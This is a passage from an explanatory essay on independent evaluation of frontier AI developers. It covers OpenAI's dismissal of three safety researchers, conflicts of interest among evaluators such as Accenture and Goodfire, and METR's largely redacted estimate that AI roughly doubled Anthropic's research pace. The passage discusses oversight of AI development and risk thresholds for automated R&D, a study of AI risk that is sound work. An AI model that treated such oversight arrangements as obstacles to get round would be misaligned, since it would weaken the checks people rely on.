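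The dispute has also involved OpenAI's own employees. On 1 October the company dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026), and Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that they were accused of sharing confidential material. The researchers later said they feared that OpenAI was walking back its promise to admit embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's phrase about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise".

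OpenAI gave a reason for the dismissals, while the researchers described a worry about its policy. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and still been right about the evaluators. It would help to know whether the disputed material was related to the outside investigations, because a dismissal for sharing too much with evaluators would discourage other staff from helping them.

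### Who pays and who chooses

Evaluators also disagree with the companies, and to some extent with each other, about what independence requires. One group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Accenture would have trouble meeting that standard. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture could still do careful work, but a harsh finding might cost it far more than the evaluation fee.

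Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer fix its models is useful, but it's a different job from reporting on the developer to the public.

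An evaluator that refuses payment still has a reason to avoid offending a company if it depends on being invited back. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its company assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who examines them. Evaluators would be under less pressure if a regulator or an independent fund assigned them to companies. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled.

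METR's record gives some grounds for confidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

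### The first findings from inside

The most substantial published findings concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, a use that no public register covers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The work began before the October agreement. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes it as separate from the embedded evaluators.

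METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence is a combined benchmark score that Anthropic calculates for its models. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

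METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This is a rough answer to the fourth question about any deployment, which is how much the AI's output contributes to the result. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, this report calculates that AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40 percent of current progress, leaving out whatever AI already contributed to the old pace. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, but even the high end of its range is far below the twelvefold gain that employees reported for their own work. The two numbers measure different things, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a model to finish training.

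A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

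Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It concluded that it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so readers have little evidence for judging whether METR overlooked one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR itself did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

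McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would also give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. I find the second argument more persuasive than most claims of trade secrecy, because publication could itself cause the harm. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside can tell how much each motive contributed. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could test the redactions by reading the full evidence and reporting whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

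Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related distinction in its title and asks how to make the results of outside access useful. For example, METR's staff saw enough in their assessment to form a judgement, but the public received mostly the judgement. That is more than the company's word alone, particularly since METR had publicly criticised the company six months earlier. It is much less than Lighthouse Reports had when Rotterdam handed over its welfare model and the journalists could calculate the scores themselves.

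OpenAI's pilots will take longer. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and the two organizations intend to follow it with a broader assessment early in the year. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to propose rules for themselves. Amodei's second essay sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has already taken, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. EconoTimes reports that by 4 December Anthropic had also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model. An evaluator could use those two weeks to test a model before internal deployment begins, though METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment.
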